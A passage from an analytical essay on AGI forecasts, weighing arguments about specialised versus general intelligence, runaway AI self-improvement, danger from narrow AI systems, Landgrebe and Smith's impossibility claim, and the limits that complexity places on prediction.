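None of these forecasts requires a mind that is good at everything. Kelly's prediction that no single entity will do everything we do better could hold even if TED-AI existed, because people would still do some remote jobs and much physical work. To contradict the forecast, a critic would have to argue that machine abilities are too loosely linked for AI to do even 95% of remote jobs by the forecast date.

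### Whether specialised intelligence rules out runaway progress

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design better machines, which would then design even better ones. Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* argued against this, partly on the ground that intelligence is specialised. He said every mind is adapted to particular problems and surroundings, and a better brain in the same surroundings wouldn't achieve much more. He argued that most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that civilisation built over thousands of years. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces tools that help with more science, but its progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown enormously.

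Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied the same year. He argued that the real world is regular enough for one kind of brain to succeed at many tasks its ancestors never faced, such as travelling to the Moon. He added that a chimpanzee raised among people has access to much of the same civilisation as a child but doesn't learn to talk, so the brain must make a large difference. He also pointed to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human play within days without studying human games.

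Yudkowsky's reply seems right about the value of better brains, although Go is unusually easy to learn alone, since a program can play against itself at no risk. Chollet's point about science is harder to answer, but it doesn't depend on specialisation, because a perfectly general mind would also find that each discovery took more work than the one before. Science is an imperfect comparison, since hiring more scientists doesn't make each of them more intelligent, whereas AI research could improve the researchers themselves.

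A runaway process of AI improving AI might not need general intelligence, because AI research is a single domain. A system that was bad at law and comedy could still improve AI if it was good enough at AI research. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a specialist of this kind. It needs coding ability and "research taste", the judgement to choose good research directions and learn from experiments.

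Whether such a specialist would lead to runaway progress depends on how quickly its improvements make further improvements easier. An important number in the project's 2025 model is how long each doubling of AI's boost to research takes compared with the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years; if each takes 20% longer, they take about 26 years. The model's median result was the slower case, counting only improvements in research taste after full automation, though doublings became faster in 38% of its simulations. These figures may be too cautious, because more computing power would speed up progress and they came before METR's report.

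Other forecasters were more doubtful about rapid acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios where AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The safety report also lists practical obstacles. Researchers often work towards ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm has helped.

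These obstacles make AI research look less like a single domain. In the two-paper experiment, the agents were much better at the engineering than at the research questions. An AI that can only code would speed up part of the work and then have to wait for people or experiments to do the rest.

The forecast also depends on getting from a specialist researcher to a broad system. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks this would happen quickly because a superhuman AI researcher could build better AIs, although he puts the chance of having one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A researcher doesn't have to master a domain to build a machine that does. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't have beaten the world chess champion themselves.

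But a machine still needs feedback to learn. Chess gives a clear result after every game, whereas a drug may take years to show its effects, and a lawyer's advice may never be tested in court. An automated researcher would probably improve performance in many of the 50 domains together, as in the table's linked case, but domains with slow feedback could lag behind. The AI Futures Project itself calls its estimate of how research ability translates into general ability very rough.

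### Danger from a narrow system

A system could also be dangerous without being general. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simple model that scores each AI out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, then multiplies the three scores to get its power.

| Type of AI | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
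| Even | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Two strengths | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

If all three take the same effort to build, the specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weak ones. A zero in any column would leave it with no power. The post therefore suggests that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

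The numbers are invented, so they show only that this is possible. The model also assumes that combining different specialists works badly. A social specialist and a spatial one together would score 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, less than either has alone. That assumption now looks too pessimistic, since general models can run specialist software.

Readers of the post argued that a narrow system has only one way to succeed, while a general one can search through many plans and pick the easiest. But they also argued that a human user can supply the generality a narrow system lacks. For example, a terrorist might supply the plan for using a program that can only design viruses.

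Forecasts of danger often depend on the chance that machines reach *any* of several abilities, and links between domains lower this chance rather than raise it. If five abilities could each cause a catastrophe, and machines have a 10% chance of reaching each by some year, the chance that they reach at least one is 41% if the abilities are independent, but only 10% if they always arrive together. So if intelligence is a loose collection of specialised skills, machines will probably take longer to surpass people at everything, but the first dangerous skill may arrive sooner.

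### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the chance of AGI is zero. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
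3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and a machine that surpasses humans is impossible too.

They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and for which averages over space and time lose information. They argue that no statistical model can reliably predict such a system from data.

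Rapaport, who worked on AI for decades, grants for the sake of argument that the brain is complex, but rejects the claim that AI has to copy it. He distinguishes simulation, which produces the same results by any method, from emulation, which also follows the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates a person doing long division without emulating the steps they follow in their head. He argues that AGI only needs to reach the range of human ability, and that simulation may be enough.

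He also thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have either. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement even if it caused some new kinds. Their claim of impossibility also often covers only "known" or "existing" mathematics. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to rule out methods nobody has invented yet.

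These replies are convincing, and recent AI adds to them. Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argue that no training material could be adequate for learning it. Language models don't emulate a brain, but they learned from text to converse well enough that most interrogators in a five-minute test took one for a human. This may not be full mastery, but it is much more than the argument would lead us to expect.

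Even a proof that AGI is impossible wouldn't justify the book's promise of "Artificial Intelligence without Fear". Landgrebe and Smith accept that narrow AI exists, and a narrow system could be dangerous for the reasons above.

### How far prediction limits any mind

The complexity of the world limits what a machine could achieve, however intelligent it was. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses an argument from Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit, because looking further ahead means considering vastly more possibilities, and small errors grow along the way.

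Weather forecasting shows how severe this can be. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence, and Sotala accepts that something similar probably applies to predicting human societies.

But he points out that a limit on prediction doesn't show that humans are close to it. He cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed fields where experts perform well, such as weather forecasting, chess and judging livestock, and fields where they perform badly, such as clinical psychology, parole decisions and stockbroking. The fields where experts perform well tend to have repeated tasks and quick feedback. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

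How much a machine could improve on poor human performance therefore depends on the cause. If experts get too little feedback, a machine that learned from a million past cases might do much better, but if the outcome is mostly chance, no machine can. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians do, so people aren't at the limit of what can be predicted in at least some of these fields. Investors choosing shares may be closer to that limit, because any pattern they notice tends to disappear once they trade on it.

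A machine can also get around some limits by reacting instead of predicting. It doesn't need to know where a rival will be in a year if it can observe every move and respond within seconds. Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that a rapid rise in its real-world capabilities can't be ruled out. In a forecast about 50 domains, a few may be too unpredictable for either machines or people ever to lead by a wide margin. A definition that requires machines to be *much* better than people in all 50 could therefore go unmet even if machines overtake people in the others.
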